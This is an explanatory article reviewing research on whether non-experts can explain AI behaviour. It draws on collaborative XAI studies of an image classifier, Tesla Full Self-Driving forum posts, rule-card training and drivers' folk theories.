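# Whether non-experts can explain AI behaviour, and when an expert is needed

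## What it means to explain an AI system, and who counts as an expert

Machine-learning systems, now the most widely used kind of artificial intelligence (AI), get their behaviour from examples. Engineers choose a design and training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rule that the finished system follows, so if it mislabels a photograph or brakes for a shadow, even its makers may have to investigate to find out why.

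Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. It began around the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, and grew quickly once neural networks, which are much harder to understand, came into general use. In most XAI studies, a program or a specialist supplies the explanation and a user receives it. Outside these studies, people also come up with their own explanations. Drivers tell one another what a car's software will do on a wet motorway, and volunteers work out which posts a content filter wrongly removes. Most of these people are non-experts, meaning that they have no training in AI or machine learning, though they may know a great deal about driving or about the one system they use. How much they can explain depends first on what someone wants to know.

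### The questions people ask

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question and sorts explanations by the question they answer. It builds on a 2009 list by Brian Lim and Anind Dey for context-aware applications, software that reacts to its user's surroundings. Lim and Dey gathered questions from a crowd of users and grouped them into types, including why the system did something, why it did not do something else, how it works and what it would do if circumstances changed. *Questioning the AI* adds two "how to" types: what would have to change for the system to give a different answer, and what could change without altering the answer. With questions about training data, output and performance, this makes nine categories.

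To illustrate these differences, suppose a phone app labels photographs of wild mushrooms, mainly to distinguish edible chanterelles from jack-o'-lanterns, which are poisonous and look similar. A user photographs a chanterelle beside a fallen log, and the app labels it "jack-o'-lantern". The user has no way of knowing that nearly all the jack-o'-lanterns in the training photographs grew on wood, and that the app's output therefore depends more on bark in the picture than on the mushroom's gills.

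| Type | Question about the mushroom app | Evidence for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What | On which photographs does it give the wrong label? | Many photographs of known species, with the app's label for each |
| Why | Why did it label this chanterelle a jack-o'-lantern? | Trials with altered pictures, the internal computation, the training photographs |
| Why not | Why did it not answer "chanterelle"? | The scores for both labels, and the features that tip one against the other |
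| What if | What would it answer with the log out of the frame? | A second photograph, run through the app |
| How to | How should the user take the picture to get "chanterelle"? | A search through changes the user can make, until the label flips |

A what-question is about the pattern of a system's behaviour, and people can answer it without seeing inside the app. They do need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge to check the behaviour against. In this case, someone has to know what the mushrooms really are. A what-if question is even easier to answer, because anyone with the app and the log can test it, but a trial on one photograph gives little evidence about the next.

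Why-questions ask for a cause inside the system or in its training, and they are harder to answer than they look. If the user crops out the log and the label changes to "chanterelle", something in the cropped part of the picture mattered this time. The network could be responding to the texture of bark, the colour brown or the dim light near fallen trees, since the trial fits all three. To find out why the app learned to rely on any of these, somebody has to open the training set and count how often such features appear with each label.

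Many why-questions also implicitly ask why one thing happened rather than another. The designers whom Liao and colleagues interviewed said that users mostly ask why after a surprise, so they want to know why what they expected didn't happen. *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (2019) sorts questions about a vision model by this contrast, with "sitting and not standing" as one kind and two persons "instead of three" as another. An answer that ignores the contrast can be true but useless. One designer, who worked on a tool for managing sales stock, complained about a feature-attribution method, which scores each input feature's contribution to the output. It would name "boot cut" as the reason a pair of trousers would not sell, leaving her wondering whether a skinny cut would have sold any better.

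In the same interviews, the designers often ranked why and why-not questions highest. They repeatedly ranked questions about accuracy last, and did not rank what-if questions high either. These rankings are second-hand, since they come from 20 design practitioners at IBM reporting on their users. Users also may not ask for a kind of answer that no product has ever offered them.

### Four things that "expert" can mean

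The word "expert" usually covers several advantages. In *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) distinguish an audience's knowledge of the technology from its knowledge of the domain, meaning the subject the system works on. They treat the information available to whatever produces the explanation as a separate matter. Experience with the particular system should also be counted separately, because people can gain it without any of the other advantages.

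Four people around the mushroom app could each have only one of AI training, domain expertise, experience with the app, and access to its records. A machine-learning engineer at another firm is an AI expert who understands how image classifiers learn shortcuts. She has never opened this app and cannot tell the poisonous jack-o'-lantern from the edible species it resembles. A mycologist, the domain expert, can see that the app's label is wrong and which features should have decided it, but does not know how a network arrives at a label. A temp has run ten thousand test photographs through the app for the company. He cannot tell the two species apart either, but he has noticed that the app tends to answer "jack-o'-lantern" when a photograph contains fallen logs, and he expects the pattern to hold. The company's lawyer has the training photographs, the system logs and the history of every version,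 but cannot interpret them.

People have different degrees of access to an AI system. An ordinary user sees only its outputs. Logs show what the system did on earlier occasions, training data and training history can help explain how it came to behave as it does, and the internal computations can show how it got from a given photograph to a label. An AI expert who sees only the outputs is in much the same position as the temp, but has better hypotheses.

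Comparisons between "experts" and "lay people" are hard to interpret because a system's developer typically has AI training, long experience with the system and full access to it. If developers explain the system better than users do, the result does not show which of these three advantages explains the difference. A user who gets a why-question wrong may lack AI training, or may only have lacked access to the photographs the system was trained on.

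The kind of expertise a person has also affects what they think to ask. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), by Liao, Pribić and colleagues, describes a team building a system to predict which hospital patients were at risk of an unplanned admission. Nine doctors and research nurses each listed between three and twelve questions they would want answered about the system, 54 in all. The team noticed that people with more experience of AI asked more questions and a wider range of them. One participant who had worked extensively with AI systems asked twelve, including why the developers had chosen this model and which medical conditions the patients in the training data had. The observation comes from only nine interviews, and this participant knew both medicine and AI, but it suggests that non-experts may not think to ask some useful questions.

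### Giving an explanation and following one

Producing an explanation and understanding someone else's are different tasks. The temp can give a correct account of when the mushroom app fails and still not follow an engineer's account of the same failure. The mycologist may be unable to work out that the app is relying on the bark, but once told, she can understand it immediately and see why relying on bark is dangerous.

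Gilpin and colleagues give a medical example in which the second job requires domain knowledge. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. On a cancer scan, it may mark the hospital's name printed on the image. The map then accurately describes a faulty model. Someone who reads it as a finding about the patient will be baffled, whereas a radiologist can see that the hospital's name is not a sign of a tumour.

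The two jobs also call for different checks. An explanation that a non-expert produces should be checked against ground truth about the system, but when a non-expert receives one, the check should be on the person. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that being an explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, because what counts as one depends on what the recipient already knows and is trying to do. In practice people often do both jobs, as students did when they explained an image classifier to one another on a question-and-answer platform. Doing one job can also help with the other. The paper cites research on learning in which people who explained something to themselves came to understand it better.

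### How to test whether somebody understands

A test of the recipient is meant to assess their mental model, which is their internal picture of how the system works. Researchers can't observe that picture directly, so they infer it from what people do or say.

Forward prediction is the most direct way to test whether someone understands a system. The researcher shows the person new inputs and asks what the system will output. For the mushroom app, the person predicts the labels the app will give, including the wrong ones. If the app is correct on 95 per cent of the photographs, a mycologist who names every species correctly will also score 95 per cent, even if she knows nothing about the app. The test measures her understanding of the app only if it includes enough of the app's mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues therefore ask for a clear reason behind the choice of cases, and they want each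 prediction to come with a confidence rating and a justification in the person's own words.

Another approach is to plant a fault and see who finds it. Hoffman and his co-authors describe a "glitch detector" task, in which people look for errors in a written explanation. A researcher can also put the fault into the system itself, for example by deliberately training a mushroom classifier to depend on bark. This test is harder because the person has to find the cause unaided, and it has the advantage that the researcher knows the right answer for certain. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions a loosely related study in which participants had to give reasons why an AI system might fail.

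Researchers can also score a person's mental model by comparing it with an expert's. The person describes how the system works, in words or in a diagram, and the researcher breaks the description into concepts, relations and propositions and counts how many also appear in the expert's description. In an example from Hoffman and his co-authors, an expert's account of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, such as "the control unit calculates car speed". The share of these that a user mentions measures how complete the user's model is. The method assumes that the expert's account is correct, which is fairly safe for a cruise control, since engineers designed it part by part, but much less safe for a neural network, where the expert may also be guessing.

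Hoffman and his co-authors recommend using more than one test because these measures do not always agree. They cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

Judges can also assess the explanation itself, without a user present, against criteria such as clarity and precision. Hoffman and his co-authors call this quality "goodness", provide a checklist for it, and insist that the judges should not be the people who built the system. For free-text explanations, these judgements are only as good as the agreement between the judges. Cohen's kappa measures that agreement for two raters as (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance, given how often each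 rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters who agree on 80 per cent of items, where chance would give 50 per cent, score 0.6.

### Why people can be satisfied and no wiser

The easiest thing to measure is satisfaction, which Hoffman and his co-authors define as how far users feel that they understand the system. Their questionnaire has people rate statements such as "This explanation of how the [software] works has sufficient detail." Eight volunteers gave good explanations of everyday technology an average score of 42.75 and bad ones 30.00. But the sample was tiny, the difference was only marginally significant, and the bad explanations were sparse and contained false statements and irrelevant details, flaws a reader might notice.

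People believe they know how a thing works in far more detail than they do, and the belief weakens when they have to explain the workings. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this in 2002 as the illusion of explanatory depth. An explanation of an AI system can strengthen the illusion. If the mushroom app adds the line "identified from shape, colour and texture", the user may accept this as the reason and look no further, although the line would fit any label the app could return. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) summarises a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues that found the illusion in explainable AI. People who saw explanations of individual outputs, too few to reveal how the system worked, overrated their understanding of it, and those without domain knowledge were especially likely to do so. Participants rated their understanding lower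 after taking a test of it.

Shymanski and his co-authors ran an experiment on deliberately uninformative explanations, which they call "placebic". The term comes from a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people will often accept an excuse with no content, at least when little is at stake. In the 2025 experiment, 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing US Social Security benefits. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group of 63 got nothing more. A second group also got a placebic message, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The third got a usable reason, such as that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. All three groups then completed ten test cases without help.

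People's test answers were off by an average of 2.52 years with usable reasons, 3.05 with placebic messages and 2.87 with no explanation. Usable reasons led to significantly smaller errors than placebic messages but not than no explanation, though the usable-reason group earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the others. Yet people were about as satisfied with the agent that gave placebic messages as with the one that gave usable reasons, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

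That last result is a little weaker than it sounds, because two of the three statements behind the score were about enjoying the agent and the collaboration, and only one was about its explanations. When participants rated how far the explanations had helped them, the data did not establish either that the two groups differed or that they were equivalent. Participants whose test answers were more accurate gave the explanations higher ratings, whichever kind they had received, and they could see how accurate they were as they went along. Almost none of the participants claimed expert knowledge of Social Security, and Shymanski and colleagues note some evidence that satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from people who know the task.

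## Students who explained an image classifier to one another

People who use an AI system work out parts of its behaviour for themselves, but usually nobody else learns what they found. *Collaborative Explainable AI* (Mamun, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) proposes a website where users of the same system could post and discuss these explanations. The paper calls this approach collaborative explainable AI (CXAI) and compares it to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

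In his master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, *Investigating the Impact of Online Human Collaboration in Explanation of AI Systems*, Mamun (2021) describes building and testing such a site. He cites a study in which people who only observed a tutoring session could learn as much as people with their own tutor, so readers of the site might benefit from discussions they took no part in. Untrained users may post wrong explanations, but Mamun argues that people can also learn from errors if they recognise them. However, readers who could easily spot a false explanation would have less need of the site, so the proportion of true posts matters a good deal.

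### Tools in leafy frames

Mamun chose an image classifier, a program that labels what is in a photograph, as the AI system that people would explain. He does not name it. His supervisor's laboratory had tested several commercial and free classifiers, and *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) lists Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson among them.

The pictures showed ordinary tools, such as a flashlight, each in ten versions. One version had a frame of leaves around the tool and another had a blue frame. Others included a sketch made from the photograph, a copy without colour and a copy with rainbow-coloured edges. A website that Mamun calls the AI Database Browser showed each picture beside the labels the classifier had returned, the classifier's confidence in each label, and whether the label was correct.

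*The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) tested 17 changes like these on people and on six popular classifiers, using pictures from ten categories of tool. None substantially impaired human recognition, but almost all harmed nearly every classifier, often catastrophically. People's predictions of how well the classifiers would do resembled human errors more than the classifiers' real ones. Mueller calls this cognitive anthropomorphism, the assumption that an AI system thinks like a person. Newcomers therefore tend to predict a classifier's behaviour poorly, and a list of surprises from someone who has studied its results could help them. The surprises date from about 2020, and later vision systems may not behave the same way.

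Unlike most users, participants also needed no domain expertise to tell whether an output was right. Someone checking the mushroom app had to know the species, but everyone here knew what a flashlight looked like, and the browser marked each label right or wrong anyway. Participants also had more access than an ordinary user, because they could look through a large set of outputs side by side.

### How participants filled the site

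Mamun gave the site the usual features of a question-and-answer forum, including keywords, comments and a "bounty" to reward people for contributing. He also added a menu of topics for posts. Some were plain requests for information, such as "What can't it do?" and "What do I have to look out for?" Others were for explaining causes, such as "Why did it do that?", or for sharing tips, such as "Here's a trick I discovered." Writers could attach references and choose more than one topic for a post. Before real posts went up, two test users searched the site while thinking aloud. They looked for answers in the posts and ignored the comments below, so Mamun changed the search results to show relevant comments beside each post.

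A group of participants then browsed the classifier's results and posted what they noticed. They wrote about how well the classifier handled each kind of alteration, where it fell short and how to get a correct label from it, and they discussed one another's posts in the comments. A second group went through the same results without using the site and listed its observations in a spreadsheet. The two sets matched "except for one or two occasions". This suggests that the posts described patterns other people could also find, and that the participants had missed little that others would notice. Since both groups looked at the same pictures, the match does not show that the patterns would hold for other pictures.

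Mamun calls the people who wrote the posts "relatively novice users of the system", which describes only their experience with it. He does not report how many there were or whether any had studied machine learning. The participants who read the explanations in the two later experiments were undergraduates at the university, but their training in AI is also unclear.

### How many of the posts were true

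The participants produced 43 explanations, which Mamun's team divided into 95 shorter passages wherever two raters agreed that an explanation covered more than one aspect of the classifier. The team then removed passages that were opinions, mostly advice about how to use or improve the classifier, which left 79 that could be judged true or false. Two raters independently compared each of these with the classifier's results. Both judged 66 of the 79 (84 per cent) correct and 1 incorrect. At least one rater judged each of the other 12 partly correct.

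To test whether the raters could recognise false statements, the team mixed in 18 decoys, which were true of a different classifier but not of this one. Both raters rejected 11 of the decoys and both accepted one as correct. At least one rater judged the remaining six partly correct. The raters could clearly tell the decoys from the real statements, but they did not firmly reject every decoy. Some may have been half true, because image classifiers often fail in similar ways. Vague wording would also make a false statement harder to reject. One real post, for example, begins with the remark that the classifier does not always get blue-framed pictures right, which is true of nearly any classifier and nearly any kind of picture.

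So the figure of 84 per cent should be treated as approximate, but it is still high for people who had only just encountered the system. *Assessing Collaborative Explanations of AI using Explanation Goodness Criteria* (Mamun, Baker and colleagues, 2021), the conference paper on these ratings, describes the explanations as "typically correct". The raters could confirm only that an explanation fitted the visible outputs. If a writer described a real pattern but gave the wrong reason for it, the outputs alone would often not reveal the mistake.

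Most of the passages were also fairly general. Both raters classed 48 of the 79 as describing either many tools under one alteration or several alterations at once, and only one as describing a single picture. An algorithmic explanation, such as a saliency map, typically accounts for one output, whereas a post about when sketches fail can also apply to other sketches.

The posts were also easy to read, scoring at about a sixth-grade level (age eleven or twelve) on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which is based on sentence and word length. Ten Stack Exchange texts about deep learning averaged more than two grades higher. The comparison is rough, because those texts covered different subjects and probably had more technical readers, but the CXAI writers evidently used little jargon.

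### Patterns without causes

Two raters also sorted all 95 passages by which of Lim and Dey's question types each one answered. They agreed that 69 answered "what", only 9 answered "why", 2 answered "how to", none answered "why not", and 6 answered none of the questions. They disagreed on the other 9. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, which is high enough to make the lopsided result believable.

Writers often chose a why-question as the topic of a post and then answered a what-question. The table counts each rater's classification separately, and a passage can appear in several rows because its writer could choose several topics.

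| Topic the writer chose | Classed as "what" | Classed as "why" | Other or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why didn't it do x? | 52 | 4 | 8 |
| Why did it do that? | 39 | 9 | 8 |
| What can't it do? | 39 | 4 | 11 |
| Here's something that surprised me | 33 | 6 | 3 |
| What do I have to look out for? | 14 | 0 | 6 |

In one post under "Why didn't it do x?", a student compared the blue-framed pictures with the originals and noticed that the classifier usually got a framed tool wrong only if it had also got the original wrong. Sometimes it labelled the framed version correctly after failing on the original. The student concluded, "It seems like the blue frame does not impair the AI consistently." This is careful work, since many people would have blamed the frame when they saw a framed picture labelled wrongly. But the post does not explain why the frame changes the label in some pictures but not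 others. The added blue might matter, or the classifier might have been so close to a tie between two labels that any small change would change the label, and the post gives no way to tell which.

Another participant came closer to a cause. The classifier tended to label tools as plants or plant-related things when the leafy frame overlapped the tool or came very close to it. The participant added, "I'm not sure if the AI is able to split up the image," meaning that it might not separate the tool from the frame. In his comparison of human and machine vision, Mueller writes that many of the errors classifiers make appear to come from their having no clear representation of what an object is. The participant had reached much the same idea as a researcher who had spent years on the subject, although neither had confirmed it for this classifier.

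Somebody could test the idea by photographing a hammer with the leaves at several distances, then replacing the leaves with green card of the same shape. If the plant labels disappeared when the card was used, leaf texture would be a more likely cause than the mere presence of a frame. Participants could not run this test because the browser only held results for a fixed set of pictures. They also could not see the classifier's internal computations or its training photographs.

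Mueller's paper shows how much explaining a classifier's choice of label can depend on knowing how it was trained. He describes a well-known set of training images with more than 100 labels for dog breeds but none for "dog". A classifier trained on these images has to name a breed even for a dog unlike any it has seen, and a label such as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" makes the guess look far more precise than it is. Other classifiers learn both broad and narrow labels, and in Mueller's tests they often labelled a noisy picture of a hammer "product" or "metal". A CXAI participant had noticed that sketches and black-and-white pictures tended to get broader labels, and found this "somewhat surprising". Someone who knew which labels the classifier had learned could at least have explained where the broad ones came from.

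The ratings are consistent with the idea that people without AI training can describe a system's behaviour but cannot explain its causes, but they do not establish it. The task was to post observations about stored results, which favours descriptions of patterns. No group of AI experts used the same browser, and experts might also have written mostly what-answers, perhaps with a few better guesses about causes. The writers' limited access may also explain why causes were missing from their answers.

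### Whether the posts helped other people

A user may need only a description of a pattern to predict what a system will do. Mamun's first experiment tested this with 69 undergraduates. About half used the CXAI site, and the rest used the AI Database Browser. After a training video, everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about how the classifier would perform on a certain type of tool in certain conditions. Eight of the questions showed new pictures of tools related to those in the browser. Participants had no time limit, and for each question they reported whether they had used the website or answered another way, such as by guessing.

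Students with the CXAI site answered 65 per cent of the questions correctly, against 54 per cent for those with the browser. The difference was statistically significant and moderate relative to the variation between students. The site's users did not take noticeably more time, though Mamun had hoped they would be faster.

Students with the CXAI site guessed more often, reporting that they answered without it on 14 per cent of questions, compared with 5 per cent for students with the browser. Mamun suggests that they may have had trouble finding a relevant post, or that some questions were simply easier to investigate by looking at the pictures. When students did use the website they had been given, they answered 73 per cent of questions correctly with the CXAI site and 55 per cent with the browser. These figures overstate the site's advantage because they leave out the questions on which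 its users gave up looking, so the overall comparison of 65 with 54 per cent is fairer.

The experiment resembles a forward-prediction test, but the students could consult the website while they answered. A student could score well by finding the right post and matching it to the question, without forming much of a mental model. Closing the website before the questions began would have shown what they had learned. The result supports the practical claim that people can answer more questions about a system with other users' written notes than by searching its outputs themselves.

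In addition, the students without the site each had to search raw results for patterns, while the students with the site could read patterns that other people had already found. Notes by an AI expert or one of the researchers might have helped as much or much more, but neither experiment included them, so neither can show how much the writers' lack of training limited the notes' usefulness.

The comparison also left out algorithmic explanations such as feature attributions. Mamun points out that many XAI systems rely on visual examples like those in the browser, so the comparison is somewhat relevant to them. *Assessing Satisfaction in and Understanding of a Collaborative Explainable AI (Cxai) System* (Mamun, Alam and colleagues, 2022) goes further, suggesting that CXAI may give useful support that "more dominant XAI approaches do not". A comparison with a browsable set of examples is weak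 evidence for that, since a saliency map might have shown that the classifier was responding to the leaves and not to the tool.

In the second experiment, 43 undergraduates imagined they were associated with a hardware store that used both websites to explain an AI system's decisions to customers. Each student answered eight questions, four with explanations from the CXAI site and four with examples from the browser. After each question, they rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for satisfaction, sufficiency, completeness and trust. The CXAI explanations scored higher on all four ratings, by a fairly small 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

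Researchers picked the three best examples from the browser for each question, while participants saw every explanation that a search of the CXAI site found. The selection may have helped the browser, but people might also rate a longer set of written comments as more complete than three pictures with tables of labels, regardless of what they learned from either. Mamun also analysed satisfaction and accuracy in separate experiments, so nobody can check whether the people who liked the explanations best also understood the classifier best. That check would be useful given the placebic messages in the Social Security experiment.

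### From ideal conditions to hospitals

Mamun acknowledges that he tested the site under ideal conditions. Every question in the experiments had an answer somewhere on the CXAI site and in the browser, so he could not observe what people do when nobody has posted about their problem. On a real site, a user might find a post about a similar case and apply it wrongly, or take the absence of warnings as a sign that the system is reliable. He defends the choice by saying that this was a first test of explanations produced without an algorithm. That is reasonable for an experiment meant to find out whether such posts can help at all, but it does not show how often they would help in ordinary use, where many problems have no post and the system may change after someone has described it.

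He also says that other groups of users might write different kinds of explanation, and suggests trying radiologists next. In *Beyond Algorithms* (2026), Mamun, Novak and Salwei propose extending CXAI to clinicians, patients and caregivers. They argue that explanations of how an algorithm works may help developers but often do little for people in clinical situations. They would combine CXAI with cognitive tutorials, which train users in how a system behaves. Linja had already tested such a tutorial in *Explicit Rule Learning* (2023), using written rule cards, first for a classifier of handwritten digits and then for Tesla's driving software.

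Mamun and his co-authors use two frameworks, SEIPS 2.0 and 3.0, to decide where in a patient's care each method belongs. They illustrate the result with two short vignettes and a design guide. They also draw on qualitative studies in which patients preferred explanations through conversation, and caregivers often struggled when an AI system's output was unclear or incomplete. Those findings give a reason to try a site where people can ask questions and reply, but they are not evidence that patients would post correct explanations.

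In a hospital, the writers would not have the column that marked each label right or wrong. A patient can report that a recommendation changed after a new blood test, or that it seemed to ignore a drug she takes. But judging whether the recommendation was wrong takes medical knowledge, and even a clinician may not know until the patient recovers or gets worse.

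## Tesla owners who explained driver-assistance software online

Most drivers have enough domain knowledge to see for themselves when an AI system drives badly, for example by steering towards the oncoming lane. They also soon gain experience with their own car. But few have any training in AI, and hardly any can see the car's records.

Despite its name, the version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) sold to the public was a driver-assistance system. It steered, accelerated and braked, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla gave a test version to a small group of US drivers in October 2020 and released it more widely a year later. By April 2022 it had an estimated 100,000 users.

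In a study published in 2022, Linja, Mamun and Mamun's supervisor, Mueller, examined what these drivers told one another online around the time of the wider release. They wanted to know whether ordinary forums were already doing what Mamun had designed his CXAI site to do. Tesla has changed the software greatly since 2021, so the faults described in the posts are those of an early version and not a reliable guide to the current one.

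### What went wrong on the road

The team started with 1,257 forum posts about FSD, written between 11 October and 8 November 2021. It kept those that described an unexpected action, a safety problem, an illegal manoeuvre or some other bad experience, along with replies that added something useful. It dropped jokes and posts that only praised the software. That left 101 opening posts and 95 replies, 196 in all. Because of this filter, the collection shows how FSD went wrong but not how often it drove well.

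To study the faults, the researchers set aside 70 posts that did not describe a driver's problem and split the other 126 into 273 reports, each about a single issue. They drew up 16 categories, and two researchers independently sorted the reports into them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62 at first. After discussing their disagreements and rewriting the definitions, they sorted all the reports again and reached 0.92, agreeing on 254 of the 273. The table gives the five largest categories, counting only reports that both researchers put in the same category.

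| Problem | Examples | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lane use | Driving in the centre of the road, going straight on from a turning lane | 71 |
| Unexpected stopping or slowing | Braking for no visible reason, stopping half a block before a stop sign | 43 |
| Jerky ride | Braking or accelerating with a sudden jerk | 22 |
| Timid approach | Hesitating over a turn or at a four-way stop | 20 |
| Impeding other vehicles | Almost hitting another car, following too closely | 17 |

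These are counts of complaints, so lane faults may not have been the most common faults on the road. The researchers suspected that drivers under-reported small, frequent problems and over-reported strange ones. Drivers pursuing an insurance claim after a serious crash might also have kept quiet. Roughly half of the 196 posts expressed frustration or anger, which the team thought was a large part of why people posted.

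### Expecting the car to drive like a person

Many of the complaints were about driving that was unlike a human's but was legal and not clearly dangerous. The researchers attributed these complaints to cognitive anthropomorphism, meaning that people expected the system to think like a person, as they do with image classifiers.

On residential streets with no painted centre line, FSD tended to drive down the middle. Where traffic drives on the right, people keep to the right of such a street even when it is empty, partly from habit and partly because another car might appear. A driver who assumes that the car is thinking ahead may expect it to move over in good time when somebody turns into the street. If it doesn't, that driver has less time to take over than one who expected the fault.

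The same expectations also helped drivers find faults, since most of the posts began with a surprise. But drivers miss faults this way when the car still behaves as they expect. If FSD stops at the right place only because the car in front has stopped, nobody has a reason to post about it until there is no car in front and FSD fails to stop.

### Many observations and few causes

The team also sorted all 196 posts by what they contributed to the discussion. Both coders classed 111 (57 per cent) as observations, meaning descriptions of what the car did, and at least one coder did so for 135 (69 per cent). Observations were the majority by either count. The figure in the study's discussion section, up to 75 per cent, is higher than these counts support.

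Between 19 and 31 per cent of the posts offered a resolution. The researchers defined a resolution loosely, as a fix, a workaround, a decision to stop using a feature or a reason for the car's behaviour. One user, for example, suggested turning off Sentry Mode, a security feature, to avoid a conflict with the driving software. Many resolutions were perfunctory. The researchers did not count causal explanations separately, so it is unclear exactly how rare they were.

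The researchers argued that why-questions will not usually be answered on a forum, because ordinary users often have no way of knowing the answer and because it depends on details of the situation that a post may leave out. Someone who writes that the car braked under a bridge may not mention the angle of the sun, the lorry in the next lane or the software version. The researchers didn't think this mattered much to owners, who cannot repair the software and mainly need to know when to take over. That is true on a road where the fault has already appeared, but on an unfamiliar road it would help owners to know whether the car had braked for the bridge, its shadow or an error in the map.

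Drivers could see some of what the software was doing on a screen in the car, which shows the vehicles it has detected and the path it plans to take. One driver was waiting behind another car at a red light when the planned path began jumping between following that car and going around it. When the light turned green, FSD tried to overtake using the left-turn lane, and the driver wrote that this had been fairly easy to predict. Other drivers complained, though, that the car did not always follow the path on the screen.

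Nobody compared the posts with recordings or vehicle logs. The researchers accepted that some drivers might have been mistaken and that activists, competitors or investors might have made up reports. They believed few posts were false because other users had confirmed the most common problems and the coders had sorted the reports consistently. The second argument is weak, since coders can agree on how to sort a false report. Confirmation from other drivers is better evidence, although drivers who have never had a problem have less reason to reply.

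The team suggested that a more structured site could have experts or officials verify posts. These verifiers could use a video to confirm that a car drifted into the middle of the road, but even an AI expert would need data from the car to confirm why.

### From forum posts to rule cards

Fewer than 200 of the 1,257 posts were useful, and they were spread over five forums, so a new owner would have had trouble finding them. The researchers proposed turning them into short lessons built around rule cards. Each card describes one regularity in a system's behaviour in words, illustrates it with pictures or videos, and shows how likely it is to hold. The card ends with a line on how often the situation comes up.

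Linja had first made such cards for a program that reads handwritten digits. One card warned that the program often mistakes a zero for a six if the writer has not closed the loop. In her count, the program had misread 78 of 100 open zeros as sixes. She had no such figure for the Tesla card on unmarked streets. Getting one would have required driving an FSD car down many streets, with and without lines, in different towns. She used a yellow traffic light instead, meaning "medium". Her scale combined how likely a fault was with how dangerous it was, so a driver could not tell from the colour whether to expect a mild fault every day or a frightening one once a year.

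She also suggested that, with no lines to follow, the software might be taking the two kerbs as the edges of its lane and centring the car between them. The guess is sensible and fits what drivers saw, but she couldn't test it without access to the software. Even if it is wrong, a driver who has learned the rule that FSD drives down the middle of unmarked streets can be ready to take over.

To test the cards, Linja recruited 47 students, all licensed drivers with no experience of autonomous vehicles. Each student learned two of four rules, either a pair about lane use or a pair about hesitant driving, and practised on video clips with feedback. They then watched 12 new clips, mostly from Tesla drivers' YouTube videos. Each clip froze partway through, and the students wrote what they thought the car would do next. They scored 30 per cent higher on the rules they had studied than on the others.

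This was a proper forward-prediction test, using real recordings of the software and answers in the students' own words, but its design favoured the cards. Linja had picked clips that illustrated the rules and had added text or boxes to some of them to point out the relevant cues, and she compared the cards only with no training. One of her studies on digits included a harder comparison. Students predicted 92 per cent of the program's labels correctly after rule cards and practice, 81 per cent after looking at examples of its right and wrong answers, and 73 per cent with no training. Stating the rule evidently helped more than leaving people to find it, at least for a simple classifier.

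*The Use of Social Forums to Train Users About Shortcomings of Tesla* (Mamun and Mueller, 2023) reports two laboratory experiments that used simulated driving scenes to test training based on information from the forums. People who received the training were better at anticipating and recognising dangerous situations. In Mamun's doctoral research, which included two simulation studies of this kind, trained people detected abnormal driving more often, but they trusted the system less and were less willing to rely on it.

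Linja found a similar fall in trust. The students' average score was 3.07 at the start, 2.87 after training and 2.70 after the test. The cards may not account for all of it, because the test gave each student two rules they had never seen, which some said afterwards had surprised them. Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result, since people who had thought FSD could handle any street were right to trust it less after learning that it couldn't.

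It is less clear that such training would make drivers safer. Both sets of experiments used simulations or videos, where noticing a hazard takes no effort and participants have not spent two hours behind the wheel. In a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, DeGuzman (2023) notes that earlier research had mixed results on whether drivers who know a system's limitations trust it or rely on it less. She also doubts that teaching limitations one by one is practical, since there may be too many to learn and remember. The Tesla forums alone produced 16 categories of problem, several of which would need more than one card.

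### What drivers think the car is thinking

When a car brakes on an empty road, its owners want a reason, and if nobody gives them one, they come up with their own. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US drivers who had owned a car with driver-assistance software for at least six months. Twelve drove Teslas, and ten of those had the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), so their accounts also concern older software. The researchers were looking for folk theories, the informal accounts of how a system works that people build from experience.

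Most of these theories were about what the car could detect. One Tesla driver thought that busy streets overwhelmed the car because it sensed every car and pedestrian at once, and that it then stopped moving. A Polestar driver thought nearly the opposite, that the software could not keep going without enough input. He had taken long drives through North Dakota and Montana, where he might not see another car for a long time. Another driver's Tesla had swerved around a deer but driven straight through large boxes and potholes, so he thought that it detected objects by size. A fourth driver said that his car would not avoid anything that did not look like a traffic cone, which is hard to reconcile with the other car swerving around a deer. These two drivers may have been describing different versions of the software, or one or both may have been wrong.

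People used these theories to decide when to drive for themselves. One driver avoided the software on crowded seaside streets. Another took over when leaving a highway for a rural road, because he had learned that the car didn't slow down soon enough for the lower limit. A driver who saw lane markings run underneath a concrete barrier at a construction site concluded that the car would follow them, and grabbed the wheel.

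A theory can be wrong about the software and still lead to a good decision. The car may have stopped in crowds because its software was overloaded, or because its makers had programmed it to yield to every pedestrian who might step out. Avoiding crowded streets is a good decision either way. The two theories differ on a street full of parked cars with nobody on foot, where only the first predicts trouble.

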